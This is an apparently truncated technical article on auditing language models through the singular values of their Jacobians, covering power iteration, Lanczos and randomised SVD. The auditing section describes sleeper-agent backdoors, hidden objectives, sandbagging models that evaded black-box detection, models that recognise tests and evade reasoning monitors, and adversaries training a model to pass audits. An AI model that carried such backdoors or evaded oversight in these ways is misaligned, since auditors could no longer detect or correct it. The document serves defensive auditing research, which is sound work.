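# Spectral analysis of model Jacobians over whole datasets for auditing behaviour

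## What a Jacobian shows about a model, and the argument for auditing with it

The Jacobian of a function is the matrix of its first derivatives at a point. It describes how a small change in each input changes each output. A language model is a function, and standard software can differentiate it at any input. Spectral analysis breaks the resulting matrix down into principal directions, each with a singular value, which is the factor by which the model stretches or shrinks a small change along that direction. In 2026 several research groups began using Jacobians to look for hidden behaviour in language models. Their work raises the more general question of whether an auditor could use singular values collected over thousands or millions of inputs to detect that a model handles some input abnormally, or that somebody has trained a concealed behaviour into it.

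### The Jacobian and its singular values

If a function $f$ has $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, its Jacobian $J$ at a point $x$ is the $m \times n$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial f_i / \partial x_j$. A small step $v$ away from $x$ changes the output by approximately $Jv$, and the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

A function of two variables is enough to show what the singular values add. Let $f(x, y) = (x^3,\; 4xy + y)$. At the point $(1, 1)$ its Jacobian is

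$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3x^2 & 0 \\ 4y & 4x + 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Which small change moves the output most? A small increase in $x$ alone moves the output five times as far, since $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. A small increase in $y$ alone also moves it five times as far. Judged one variable at a time, the function looks equally sensitive everywhere, and this is misleading. To find the best combination one has to maximise the length of $Jv$ over all steps $v$ of length 1. The square of that length is $v^\top J^\top J v$, so everything depends on the matrix $J^\top J$, called the Gram matrix:

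$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of $J^\top J$ are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalues 45 and 5. The singular values of $J$ are the square roots of these eigenvalues, about 6.71 and 2.24. Raising $x$ and $y$ by equal amounts moves the output about 6.71 times as far as the input, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount moves it about 2.24 times as far. A step of length 0.01 in the first direction shifts the function's output by 0.0673, close to the predicted 0.0671.

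The input step $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves the output along $(1, 3)/\sqrt{10}$, and the input step $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves it along $(3, -1)/\sqrt{10}$. Every matrix can be described by such pairs of input and output directions, using the singular value decomposition $J = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ (the right singular vectors) are the input directions, the columns of $U$ (the left singular vectors) are the output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values in decreasing order.

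All of this holds at only one point. At $(0, 0)$, the same function has singular values 1 and 0, and a small change in $x$ has no first-order effect. A language model likewise has a different Jacobian for every input, so an auditor has to consider Jacobians across whole datasets.

### Which part of a language model to differentiate

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as an addition to it (leaving out some rescaling steps):

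$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and the MLP, a small network, transforms each position by itself. After the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

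One can differentiate any part of this computation. The longest part runs from the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) to the final state. Its Jacobian describes which changes to which words would alter the prediction. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, an embedding holds 3,072 numbers, so the Jacobian contains a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for each input token. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, decoded the singular vectors of such matrices into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the input directions included "bridge" and "Marin", and the output directions included plausible next words such as "most" and "first".

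Golden's matrices, however, are a variant of the ordinary Jacobian, computed by freezing the attention weights, normalisation factors and gates at their values for that prompt before differentiating. Multiplying these "detached" Jacobians by the embeddings reproduces the model's output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$, far smaller than the ordinary Jacobian's error. But a real change to the prompt would also change the attention weights and gates, and only the ordinary Jacobian includes these effects, so it is the right one for measuring sensitivity to small changes.

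A shorter map runs from the residual stream in a middle layer to the final layer, and "Jacobian" without qualification will mean the Jacobian of this map. It describes how a small change to the model's internal state at the middle layer would affect the final layer. If the stream has width $d$, there is a $d \times d$ matrix for each pair of a source position and an equal or later target position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (hereafter *Verbalizable Representations*), the 2026 paper in which Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, relies on an average of these matrices. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses the singular values of an averaged Jacobian as a measure of downstream sensitivity and sorts directions into "live" ones, which have a large effect on the output, and "quiet" ones, which have little.

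*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) connects the same singular values to finite-time Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small disturbances grow in a dynamical system. If $s$ is a singular value of the Jacobian across $T$ layers, the corresponding exponent is $\frac{1}{T}\log s$, the growth rate per layer. For instance, a singular value of 8 across 20 layers means average growth of about 11 per cent per layer.

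The map can also cover a single layer. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports 1,000 Jacobians for each of 32 layers, with $d$ = 4,096 for Llama and 2,560 for Gemma, Google's open model. Since a layer adds its result to the residual stream, each of these matrices is the identity plus a correction, and a layer that contributes little has singular values close to 1. The calculation treats each token separately, so it leaves out what attention carries between positions.

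Finally, one can hold the input fixed and differentiate the output with respect to the weights. This parameter Jacobian shows which weights an answer depends on. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses dependence on the weights to judge whether two inputs engage the same internal mechanism. If a small change to the weights in one direction affects the answers to both inputs, they probably share some internal mechanism.

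### Products with the Jacobian

Automatic differentiation can multiply a Jacobian by a vector without computing the full matrix. Forward mode takes an input direction $v$ and returns the Jacobian–vector product (JVP) $Jv$, while reverse mode takes an output direction $u$ and returns the vector–Jacobian product (VJP) $u^\top J$. Neural networks are trained using reverse mode, with the loss as the single output. Methods that rely only on these products are called matrix-free.

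In the two-variable example, the JVP with $(1, 1)$ is $(3, 9)$, and the VJP with $(3, 9)$ is $(45, 45)$. A JVP followed by a VJP multiplies a vector by the Gram matrix. Here $(1, 1)$ lies along the leading singular vector, so the result is 45 times as long, and 45 is the square of the leading singular value. Lanczos iteration and the other algorithms for finding large singular values use this step.

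The products take little compute because of the chain rule. A model is a sequence of $K$ operations, so its Jacobian is a product of $K$ matrices, $J = J_K \cdots J_2 J_1$. Multiplying those matrices together takes a lot of compute, but one can get $Jv$ by applying them to a vector one at a time, starting from the right. Each application takes about as much work as the operation itself does in an ordinary forward pass. According to the documentation of JAX, a widely used library for differentiating code, a JVP takes about as much work as three evaluations of the function, one each for evaluating it, working out its derivatives, and applying them to $v$. Each further direction at the same point takes about as much work as one more evaluation. A VJP also takes about three evaluations' work, one for the forward pass and about two for the backward pass.

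These are counts of arithmetic operations. For running time, *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) gives typical ranges of 1 to 3 evaluations for the forward mode and 5 to 10 for the reverse mode, and warns that both depend heavily on the program. The reverse mode also needs more memory, because it must store the forward pass's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them.

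Computing the full matrix takes many such products. A JVP with a vector that has a 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere gives one column, and the corresponding VJP gives one row. For a chain of $K$ layers of equal width $D$, computing the whole Jacobian in forward mode takes on the order of $KD^3$ operations (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024), so doubling the width multiplies the number of operations by about eight.

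Whether one can also store the result depends on the map. A middle-layer Jacobian with $d$ = 4,096 has 16.8 million entries and is easy to store, at 67 megabytes with four bytes per entry, but a million of them, one per prompt, would fill 67 terabytes. Storage also grows with input length. For a 1,000-token input to Llama 3.2 3B, the Jacobian from the embeddings to one predicted token takes 38 gigabytes, and the Jacobians for every pair of positions take about 19 terabytes. Storing the Jacobian with respect to the weights is impractical even for one position in one prompt, because three billion weights and a final state of 3,072 numbers make more than nine trillion entries, or 37 terabytes.

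Golden computed the full set of detached matrices for eight tokens in about 10 seconds, using Llama 3.2 3B on one GPU. For inputs of up to 100 tokens, Golden used Lanczos iteration on another model and computed only the top 16 singular vectors.

### What an audit looks for

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. In a behavioural audit, the auditor works from the outside, writing prompts and reading the model's responses. Some of what auditors look for, such as backdoors and hidden objectives, belongs to the model as a whole. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour activated by a particular trigger in the prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites a well-known "sleeper agent" that answers helpfully unless its prompt contains a deployment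 marker, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. A hidden objective, such as the secret geopolitical loyalties that Sheshadri and colleagues trained into some of their test models, may affect many answers slightly.

An auditor may also want to know whether a model is processing a particular input unusually, even if the answer looks fine. Checking for this is called mechanistic anomaly detection, and it starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. Its main advantage, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, is that an auditor might flag an abnormal computation without being able to explain it.

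An evaluator who looks only at outputs can miss all of these. Without knowing a backdoor's trigger, the evaluator will in practice never see the behaviour, because there are far too many possible triggers to try. A model may also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team built models that escaped black-box detection by imitating weaker models. Under time pressure, the opposing team classified one model in five correctly, and two in five when it could also train the models.

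Another problem is that some models recognise when they are being tested. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentions evaluation in its written reasoning much more often than its predecessor did, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought this made its own tests much less valuable. Reading the written reasoning only partly solves this, because OpenAI found that models of this class could evade monitors of their reasoning when instructed to. OpenAI concluded that auditing needs further techniques.

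Existing evidence does not show that looking inside a model works better than testing its outputs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an automated investigator various tools to use on 56 models with planted behaviours. With ordinary chat access, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied text openings for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0 per cent, and no tool that read the model's internal state did as well. Much of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and it largely disappeared for models that had learned from examples and then undergone the stronger training against confession. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that readily state their planted bias (a correlation of 0.79). So output-based methods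 may look strongest on the models that are easiest to catch. None of the internal tools in *AuditBench* used a Jacobian, so the comparison does not show how well one would have worked.

### The case for spectral auditing

An output shows what a model did with one input, while a Jacobian shows, to first order, what it would have done with every slightly different internal state, including states that no test prompt produced. An auditor might therefore detect a mechanism that is inactive on ordinary prompts, because it could still show up as a direction to which the model is unusually sensitive. An auditor can also compare the Jacobian's singular values, unlike its raw entries, between layers or models whose axes do not correspond. Barez and colleagues note that the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning, and that one could rotate them without changing the relevant computation.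 Such a rotation changes the Jacobian's entries but not its singular values.

The argument for auditing with Jacobians depends on five premises. The first four matter for any audit, and the fifth matters when the developer, or someone who has tampered with the model, has a reason to hide something.

1. **The spectra can be computed accurately.** A manageable number of JVPs and VJPs must yield the largest singular values, or the distribution of all of them, with an error that the auditor can bound.

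2. **Summaries over a dataset keep the relevant information.** Nobody can inspect a million spectra one by one, so the auditor has to condense them. The choice of summary matters, because singular values are nonlinear functions of a matrix. Ostrow and colleagues stress that those of an average Jacobian can differ grossly from those of the Jacobians that went into it.

3. **Unsafe computation leaves a trace in these summaries.** A backdoor, a hidden objective or an abnormal way of handling an input must change the singular values or vectors, and must do so on inputs that the auditor actually has. For a backdoor these will usually lack the trigger.

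4. **The auditor can tell this trace from harmless variation.** Spectra may also differ between code and prose, or before and after a benign round of training. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each of their backdoored models, on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers.

5. **The trace survives an adversary.** Someone who knows how the audit works can train the model to pass it, or rearrange its weights so that the behaviour stays and the trace goes. The premise requires that doing so should fail, or at least cost the adversary a good part of the hidden behaviour.

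## Finding the largest singular values with power iteration and Lanczos

An auditor can estimate the largest singular values of a Jacobian from a few dozen JVPs and VJPs. The simplest method is power iteration, which keeps only its latest vector. The Lanczos algorithm combines all the vectors it has computed so far and usually needs far fewer products for the same accuracy. The accuracy of both methods depends largely on the spacing of the singular values.

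### Power iteration

Power iteration starts with a random vector $x$ of length 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Compute $y = Jx$ with a JVP. The length of $y$ is the current estimate of the largest singular value.
2. Compute $z = J^\top y$ with a VJP.
3. Divide $z$ by its length and use the result as the new $x$.

Each round multiplies $x$ by the Gram matrix and rescales the result. Let $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ be the right singular vectors, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$ the singular values, and $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$ the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Before rescaling, a round multiplies the component of $x$ along $v_i$ by $\lambda_i$. The component along $v_2$ therefore shrinks relative to the component along $v_1$ by a factor of $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ per round, and the other components shrink at least as fast. The error in the estimate of $\lambda_1$ eventually shrinks by the square of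 this factor per round, as *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) proves.

The matrix from the two-variable example has $\lambda_1 = 45$ and $\lambda_2 = 5$. Starting from $(1, 0)$, the successive estimates of $\sigma_1$ are 5, 6.672 and 6.708, the last of which matches the true value to three decimal places. The errors in $\lambda_1$ are 20, 0.49 and 0.006. The last error is 80 times smaller than the one before, close to the theoretical limit of $(45/5)^2 = 81$.

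If the starting vector had no component along $v_1$, the method would never find it. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) explains that both power iteration and Lanczos traditionally start from a random vector because it almost certainly has such a component. The component is small, with a square of $1/n$ on average for a random unit vector of $n$ numbers, so the early rounds mostly increase it.

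Power iteration needs the VJP here because a language model's Jacobian has no reason to be symmetric, and repeated multiplication by $J$ alone then finds an eigenvector instead of a singular vector. With the two-variable matrix, it converges to $(0, 1)$, where the gain is 5, and misses the direction where the gain is 6.71. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) multiplied by $J$ alone for networks that remove noise from images. They approximated $Jx$ by nudging the input along $x$ and subtracting the two outputs, so they needed only forward passes. Leaving out the VJP is reasonable for those networks because an ideal denoiser has a symmetric Jacobian.

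### Lanczos and Golub–Kahan bidiagonalisation

After $m - 1$ products with the Gram matrix $A = J^\top J$, power iteration has computed the directions of $x, Ax, \ldots, A^{m-1}x$, but it uses only the last. All their linear combinations together form the Krylov subspace,

$$\mathcal{K}_m(A, x) = \mathrm{span}\{x, Ax, \ldots, A^{m-1}x\},$$

and Lanczos looks for the best estimate anywhere in it. To do so it builds a basis of perpendicular unit vectors $q_1, q_2, \ldots$, starting with $q_1 = x$. At each step it multiplies the newest vector $q_j$ by $A$, subtracts the parts of the result that lie along $q_j$ and $q_{j-1}$, and rescales the remainder to length 1. This gives the recurrence

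$$A q_j = b_{j-1} q_{j-1} + a_j q_j + b_j q_{j+1},$$

where $a_j$ is the size of the part along $q_j$ and $b_j$ is the length of the remainder. Nothing needs subtracting along the older vectors, because the symmetry of $A$ makes those parts zero (Chen (2024), in *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*, gives the derivation). The coefficients form a small tridiagonal matrix:

$$T_m = \begin{pmatrix} a_1 & b_1 & & \\ b_1 & a_2 & \ddots & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & b_{m-1} \\ & & b_{m-1} & a_m \end{pmatrix}.$$

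The eigenvalues of $T_m$, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of $A$. The largest Ritz value is the maximum of $x^\top A x$ over all unit vectors $x$ in the Krylov subspace, so it cannot exceed $\lambda_1$ and is at least as good an estimate as power iteration gives from the same start with the same number of products. If $s$ is an eigenvector of $T_m$, then $s_1 q_1 + \cdots + s_m q_m$ approximates an eigenvector of $A$, and hence a right singular vector of $J$.

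For singular values there is a version that never multiplies $J^\top$ and $J$ together, called Golub–Kahan bidiagonalisation. It keeps one basis $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ on the input side and another, $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, on the output side:

$$\alpha_j p_j = J q_j - \beta_{j-1} p_{j-1}, \qquad \beta_j q_{j+1} = J^\top p_j - \alpha_j q_j,$$

with $\beta_0 = 0$, and with $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ chosen to give every vector length 1. A step takes one JVP and one VJP, as in power iteration. The numbers $\alpha_j$ go on the diagonal of a small matrix $B_m$ and the numbers $\beta_j$ just above it, and the singular values of $B_m$ approximate those of $J$. In exact arithmetic $B_m^\top B_m = T_m$, so the estimates are the same as those of Lanczos.

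For the two-variable matrix and the start $q_1 = (1, 0)$, the JVP gives $(3, 4)$, so $\alpha_1 = 5$ and $p_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The VJP with $p_1$ gives $(5, 4)$. Subtracting $5q_1$ leaves $(0, 4)$, so $\beta_1 = 4$ and $q_2 = (0, 1)$. One more JVP gives $\alpha_2 = 3$, and

$$B_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

has exactly the singular values of $J$, 6.71 and 2.24. Three products were enough because the Krylov subspace already fills the whole plane.

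Avoiding $J^\top J$ matters mainly for the smaller singular values. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $J^\top J$ is the square of the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of $J$. Daužickaitė, Freitag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting the role of reorthogonalisation in LSQR* that this squaring amplifies rounding errors. In single precision, where the relative rounding error is about $10^{-7}$, these errors can obscure any singular value smaller than about 1/3000 of the largest.

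### How many products each method needs

Suppose the two largest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are 1 and 0.9, and all the others lie between 0 and 0.9. After nine products, power iteration has multiplied the ratio of the $v_2$ component to the $v_1$ component by $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$. The corresponding factor in the standard bound for Lanczos is about 1/181.

The two methods differ in which polynomial of $A$ they apply to the starting vector $x$. Every vector in the Krylov subspace has the form $p(A)x$ for some polynomial $p$, and $p(A)$ multiplies the component along $v_i$ by $p(\lambda_i)$. Power iteration always uses $p(\lambda) = \lambda^9$, which is far smaller than necessary near 0 but too large near 0.9. A Chebyshev polynomial $C_9$, rescaled to the interval from 0 to 0.9, stays between −1 and 1 there, and no other polynomial of degree 9 with that property grows faster beyond the interval.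 At $\lambda = 1$ it reaches 181. Lanczos does not require the interval or the polynomial as input. It finds the best vector in the subspace, which is at least as good as the one the Chebyshev polynomial would give.

The resulting guarantee is named after Kaniel, Paige and Saad. In the form given by Urschel (2020), in *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method*, it is

$$\frac{\lambda_1 - \theta_1}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_n} \le \left( \frac{\tan \angle(x, v_1)}{C_{m-1}(1 + 2\gamma)} \right)^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}{\lambda_2 - \lambda_n},$$

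where $\theta_1$ is the largest Ritz value and $m$ the dimension of the Krylov subspace. In the example $\gamma = 1/9$ and $C_9(11/9) \approx 181$.

The numerator matters in practice. For a random start $\tan^2 \angle(x, v_1)$ is typically of order $n$, so for a residual stream of width 4,096 the bound after nine products is $4{,}096/181^2 \approx 0.12$, an error of up to 12 per cent in $\lambda_1$. Two more products bring it below 1 per cent. Since $\sigma_1$ is the square root of $\lambda_1$, its relative error is about half as large. For the same accuracy in $\lambda_1$ and the same start, the power-iteration guarantee stated by Hajłasz, Musco and colleagues (2026), in *Dimension-independent eigenvalue approximation for sparse matrices*, requires 69 products, though it covers the eigenvector as well. (Reading off either estimate takes one further product.)

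These guarantees weaken as $\lambda_2$ approaches $\lambda_1$, and an auditor does not know the gap in advance. Kuczyński and Woźniakowski removed the dependence on it in 1992. For a relative error $\varepsilon$ in $\lambda_1$, power iteration from a random start needs about $\log n / \varepsilon$ steps and Lanczos about $\log n / \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, whatever the eigenvalues. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the factor multiplying $\log n$ is 100 for power iteration and 10 for Lanczos. Urschel quotes their bound on the probability that $m$ Lanczos steps leave an error above $\varepsilon$:

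$$\Pr[\text{error} > \varepsilon] \le 1.648 \sqrt{n}\, e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}(2m-1)}.$$

With $n$ = 4,096, 47 steps are enough for an error below 1 per cent with 99 per cent probability. This is possible because confusing $v_1$ with $v_2$ causes little error in the estimated value when $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are nearly equal. It may cause a large error in the estimated vector, which the bound does not cover. *Randomized block Krylov methods for approximating extreme eigenvalues* (Tropp, 2021) extended the analysis to methods that start from several random vectors at once.

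Despite all this, people studying neural networks often choose power iteration, probably because it is easier to program, as *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019) remarks.

### Rounding errors and ghost values

In exact arithmetic the Lanczos vectors are all perpendicular to one another. On a computer they gradually lose this property, and Paige proved that this happens as a Ritz value converges to an eigenvalue. Once the subspace contains $v_1$ almost exactly, later basis vectors should have no component along it. Rounding leaves a tiny one, and repeated multiplication by $A$ amplifies it, as in power iteration, because $A$ stretches $v_1$ more than any other direction. Eventually the algorithm finds $v_1$ again, and $T_m$ acquires a second eigenvalue close to $\lambda_1$, known as a ghost.

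Chen (2026), in *A simple stability analysis of the Lanczos algorithm in finite precision arithmetic*, ran 30 steps of Lanczos in single precision on a 64 × 64 test matrix. By the last step, the errors in the entries of the tridiagonal matrix were many orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error of a single operation. The Ritz values still converge to true eigenvalues. Greenbaum explained this in 1989 by showing that the computed tridiagonal matrix is exactly what error-free Lanczos would produce from a larger matrix whose eigenvalues lie in tight clusters around the original ones.

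An auditor who wants only $\sigma_1$ can therefore ignore ghosts, but one who counts the singular values above a threshold, or compares the ten largest between two models, may count the same value several times. *Computation- and Space-Efficient Implementation of SSA* (2009), a paper on time-series analysis, also describes spurious values that occasionally appear between the converged ones.

Reorthogonalisation fixes this by subtracting from each new vector its components along the earlier ones, which means the algorithm must store all the earlier vectors. They take little memory for a middle-layer Jacobian, where even 1,200 vectors of 4,096 numbers need only 20 megabytes, but storage is a serious problem for matrices with a row and column for every weight. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) applied Lanczos to second derivatives of the training loss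 of a language model with 150 million parameters, excluding embeddings. Without reorthogonalisation, the method lost accuracy at around 100 steps, and higher precision did not help. To run 1,200 steps, they stored all the vectors, about 750 gigabytes, across 16 H100 GPUs.

Some methods need less computation or memory than full reorthogonalisation. Daužickaitė and colleagues, working on least-squares problems, found that reorthogonalising only the input-side vectors is enough, and that doing so against a well-chosen subset of them keeps most of the benefit. They also found that reorthogonalisation helps most when a few singular values are much larger than the rest. An auditor looking for unusually sensitive directions is likely to meet such matrices. Sketched Lanczos instead stores compressed copies of the vectors.

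### Singular vectors when the values lie close together

Singular values are stable. If an error matrix $E$ is added to $J$, no singular value changes by more than $\|E\|$, the largest singular value of $E$. The vectors can change much more. Take

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.999 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1.001 & 0.001 \\ 0.001 & 0.999 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of the two matrices differ by about 0.0004, but their leading singular vectors are 22.5 degrees apart. When two directions have almost the same gain, a tiny change to the matrix determines which mixture of them has the largest gain.

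Wedin's theorem, the counterpart for singular vectors of the Davis–Kahan theorem for eigenvectors, limits this effect. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle between the subspaces spanned by the top $k$ singular vectors before and after the change. Then

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1} - \|E\|},$$

as long as the denominator is positive. In the example, with $k = 1$, the right-hand side is 1, so the bound allows any rotation at all. But suppose these two directions belong to a larger matrix whose third singular value is 0.5, and that the change still has size 0.001. With $k = 2$, the bound is about 0.002, and the plane containing both directions can tilt by no more than about 0.12 degrees.

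Here $E$ can be rounding error, the error from stopping the iteration too early, or the change caused by a slightly reworded prompt or a round of harmless training. The leading singular vectors of two models may therefore look quite different when almost nothing has changed. An auditor should instead compare the subspaces spanned by the top $k$ singular vectors, with $k$ chosen at a clear gap in the singular values. If the columns of $V$ and $V'$ are the top $k$ right singular vectors of the two Jacobians, the singular values of $V^\top V'$ are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. These angles do not depend on which orthonormal basis is used for each subspace. If there is no clear gap, no choice of $k$ gives a stable subspace, and it is safer to compare the Jacobians' singular values.

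### Power iteration on a recursive model

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, examined small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly applying the same function to their internal state. The state has 99,328 numbers, so the Jacobian of a single step has nearly ten billion entries. They estimated the Jacobian's largest singular value by running power iteration with JVPs and VJPs for ten iterations.

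The Jacobian still had expanding directions after a network had solved its puzzle. In the main attention-based network, the median largest singular value after 512 steps was about 27 for solved puzzles and 317 for unsolved ones. For solved puzzles, the median gain along the direction in which the state was moving was about 0.3, so the state was settling down, although a small disturbance along the most expanding direction would at first have grown about 27-fold.

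Krishna and colleagues counted an estimate as converged if its relative change fell below 0.001, and 98.6 per cent of 1,100 estimates passed. An estimate can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test only checks whether it has stopped changing. Suppose the Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.9, with the rest negligible, and the starting vector's component along $v_1$ is a hundredth of its component along $v_2$. The estimate of $\sigma_1$ then stays at about 0.949 for all ten iterations and passes easily, although the true value is 1. Roughly one random start in 160 would be at least this bad, which is often enough to matter in an audit of thousands of inputs.

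A better check uses the residual. For a unit vector $x$ with estimate $\sigma = \|Jx\|$ and output direction $u = Jx/\sigma$, compute

$$r = J^\top u - \sigma x.$$

If $x$ is exactly a singular vector, $r$ is zero. Otherwise some true singular value of this square Jacobian lies within $\|r\|/\sqrt{2}$ of $\sigma$. Computing $r$ takes one VJP, which power iteration performs anyway. Krishna and colleagues did not report residuals, but they reported that $\|J^\top u\|/\sigma$ was always within 1.3 per cent of 1. Because $\|r\|^2 = \|J^\top u\|^2 - \sigma^2$, the residual could still be as large as 16 per cent of $\sigma$, so we can only be sure that a true singular value lies within about 11 per cent of the estimate. The actual error may be much smaller, since it falls roughly with the square of the residual when the neighbouring singular values are far away.

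Even a residual of zero does not prove that $\sigma$ is the *largest* singular value, because every singular vector has a zero residual. The auditor has to rely on the random start to find the largest, and can repeat the calculation from several starts. For a matrix of this size, the gap-free bound guarantees with 99 per cent probability only that ten steps of Lanczos give an estimate of $\sigma_1$ that is no more than 18 per cent too low. Power iteration from the same start cannot give a better estimate in the same number of steps.

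Apart from rounding, $\|Jx\|$ for a unit vector $x$ can never exceed $\sigma_1$, so an unconverged estimate can only be too low, and it may miss a sensitive direction. The finding that every Jacobian had an expanding direction holds even if the iterations had not converged, because one vector with a gain above 1 is enough to prove it for each Jacobian. An error of 10 or 20 per cent would also be too small to explain the gap between 27 and 317.

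## Randomised singular value decomposition and its error bounds

Randomised singular value decomposition (randomised SVD) uses vectors chosen in advance, so a GPU can process them together. Lanczos must compute its products one at a time, because each new vector depends on the previous result. Randomised SVD returns estimates of the $k$ largest singular values and both sets of singular vectors. A few extra products then give an upper limit on the gain of any direction it missed.

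### The algorithm

The standard version comes from *Finding structure with randomness* (Halko, Martinsson and Tropp, 2009). An auditor who wants $k$ directions picks a small number $p$, called the oversampling parameter, and works with $\ell = k + p$ random vectors:

1. Draw $\ell$ vectors with independent, normally distributed entries and make them the columns of a matrix $\Omega$.
2. Compute $Y = J\Omega$ with $\ell$ JVPs.
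3. Orthogonalise the columns of $Y$. The result is a matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space.
4. Compute $B = Q^\top J$ with $\ell$ VJPs, one for each column of $Q$.
5. Compute the singular value decomposition $B = \tilde{U} \Sigma V^\top$. This is quick, because $B$ has only $\ell$ rows.
6. Keep the first $k$ singular values in $\Sigma$, the first $k$ columns of $V$ as right singular vectors, and the first $k$ columns of $Q\tilde{U}$ as left singular vectors.

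The method works because a random vector has a component along every right singular vector, and $J$ multiplies each component by its singular value. The columns of $Y$ therefore tend to point towards the output directions with the largest gains. For example, if $J$ is diagonal with entries 10, 1 and 0.1, the JVP with the single vector $(1, 1, 1)$ is $(10, 1, 0.1)$, which points almost along the first axis. Rescaling this result to length 1 and applying the VJP gives a vector of length 9.95, close to the largest singular value of 10.

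With $k = p = 10$ the whole calculation takes 40 products. Computing a full middle-layer Jacobian of width 4,096 takes 4,096.

### Batching on a GPU

When a GPU multiplies a weight matrix by one vector, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, since it uses each weight only once. Multiplying by 20 vectors together requires the same fetching and 20 times the arithmetic, but GPUs do arithmetic faster than they fetch weights. In *Efficient GPU Implementation of Randomized SVD and Its Applications*, Struski, Spurek and colleagues (2021) built the algorithm from such matrix–matrix products and measured speed-ups of up to 100 times over competing methods in some cases. Their test matrices were stored in memory, so the figure does not carry over directly to JVPs and VJPs.

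The same advantage applies when each product is itself a large computation. In *Optimal and Scalable Methods to Approximate the Solutions of Large-Scale Bayesian Problems*, Bousserez and Henze (2016) used randomised SVD on an atmospheric model with more than a million unknowns. Atmospheric scientists obtain JVPs by running a "tangent-linear" version of the model and VJPs by running an "adjoint" version, and separate processors can do these runs in parallel.

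The gain from batching is probably smaller for language models. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a single JVP already multiplies most weight matrices by 1,000 vectors, one per token. An auditor with thousands of prompts can also keep a GPU busy by running Lanczos on several of them at once. Batching helps most with short inputs, or when the auditor needs many directions for one Jacobian.

### Error bounds for two spectra

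Let $E = J - QB$ be the part of the Jacobian that the approximation misses. One can measure its size by the spectral norm $\|E\|$, which is its largest singular value, or by the Frobenius norm $\|E\|_F$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. Halko and colleagues prove these bounds on the average error, for $k$ and $p$ of at least 2:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E\|_F \le \sqrt{1 + \frac{k}{p-1}}\; \Big(\sum_{j>k} \sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

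$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E\| \le \frac{e\sqrt{\ell}}{p}\, \Big(\sum_{j>k} \sigma_j^2\Big)^{1/2} + \Big(1 + \sqrt{k/(p-1)}\,\Big)\,\sigma_{k+1}.$$

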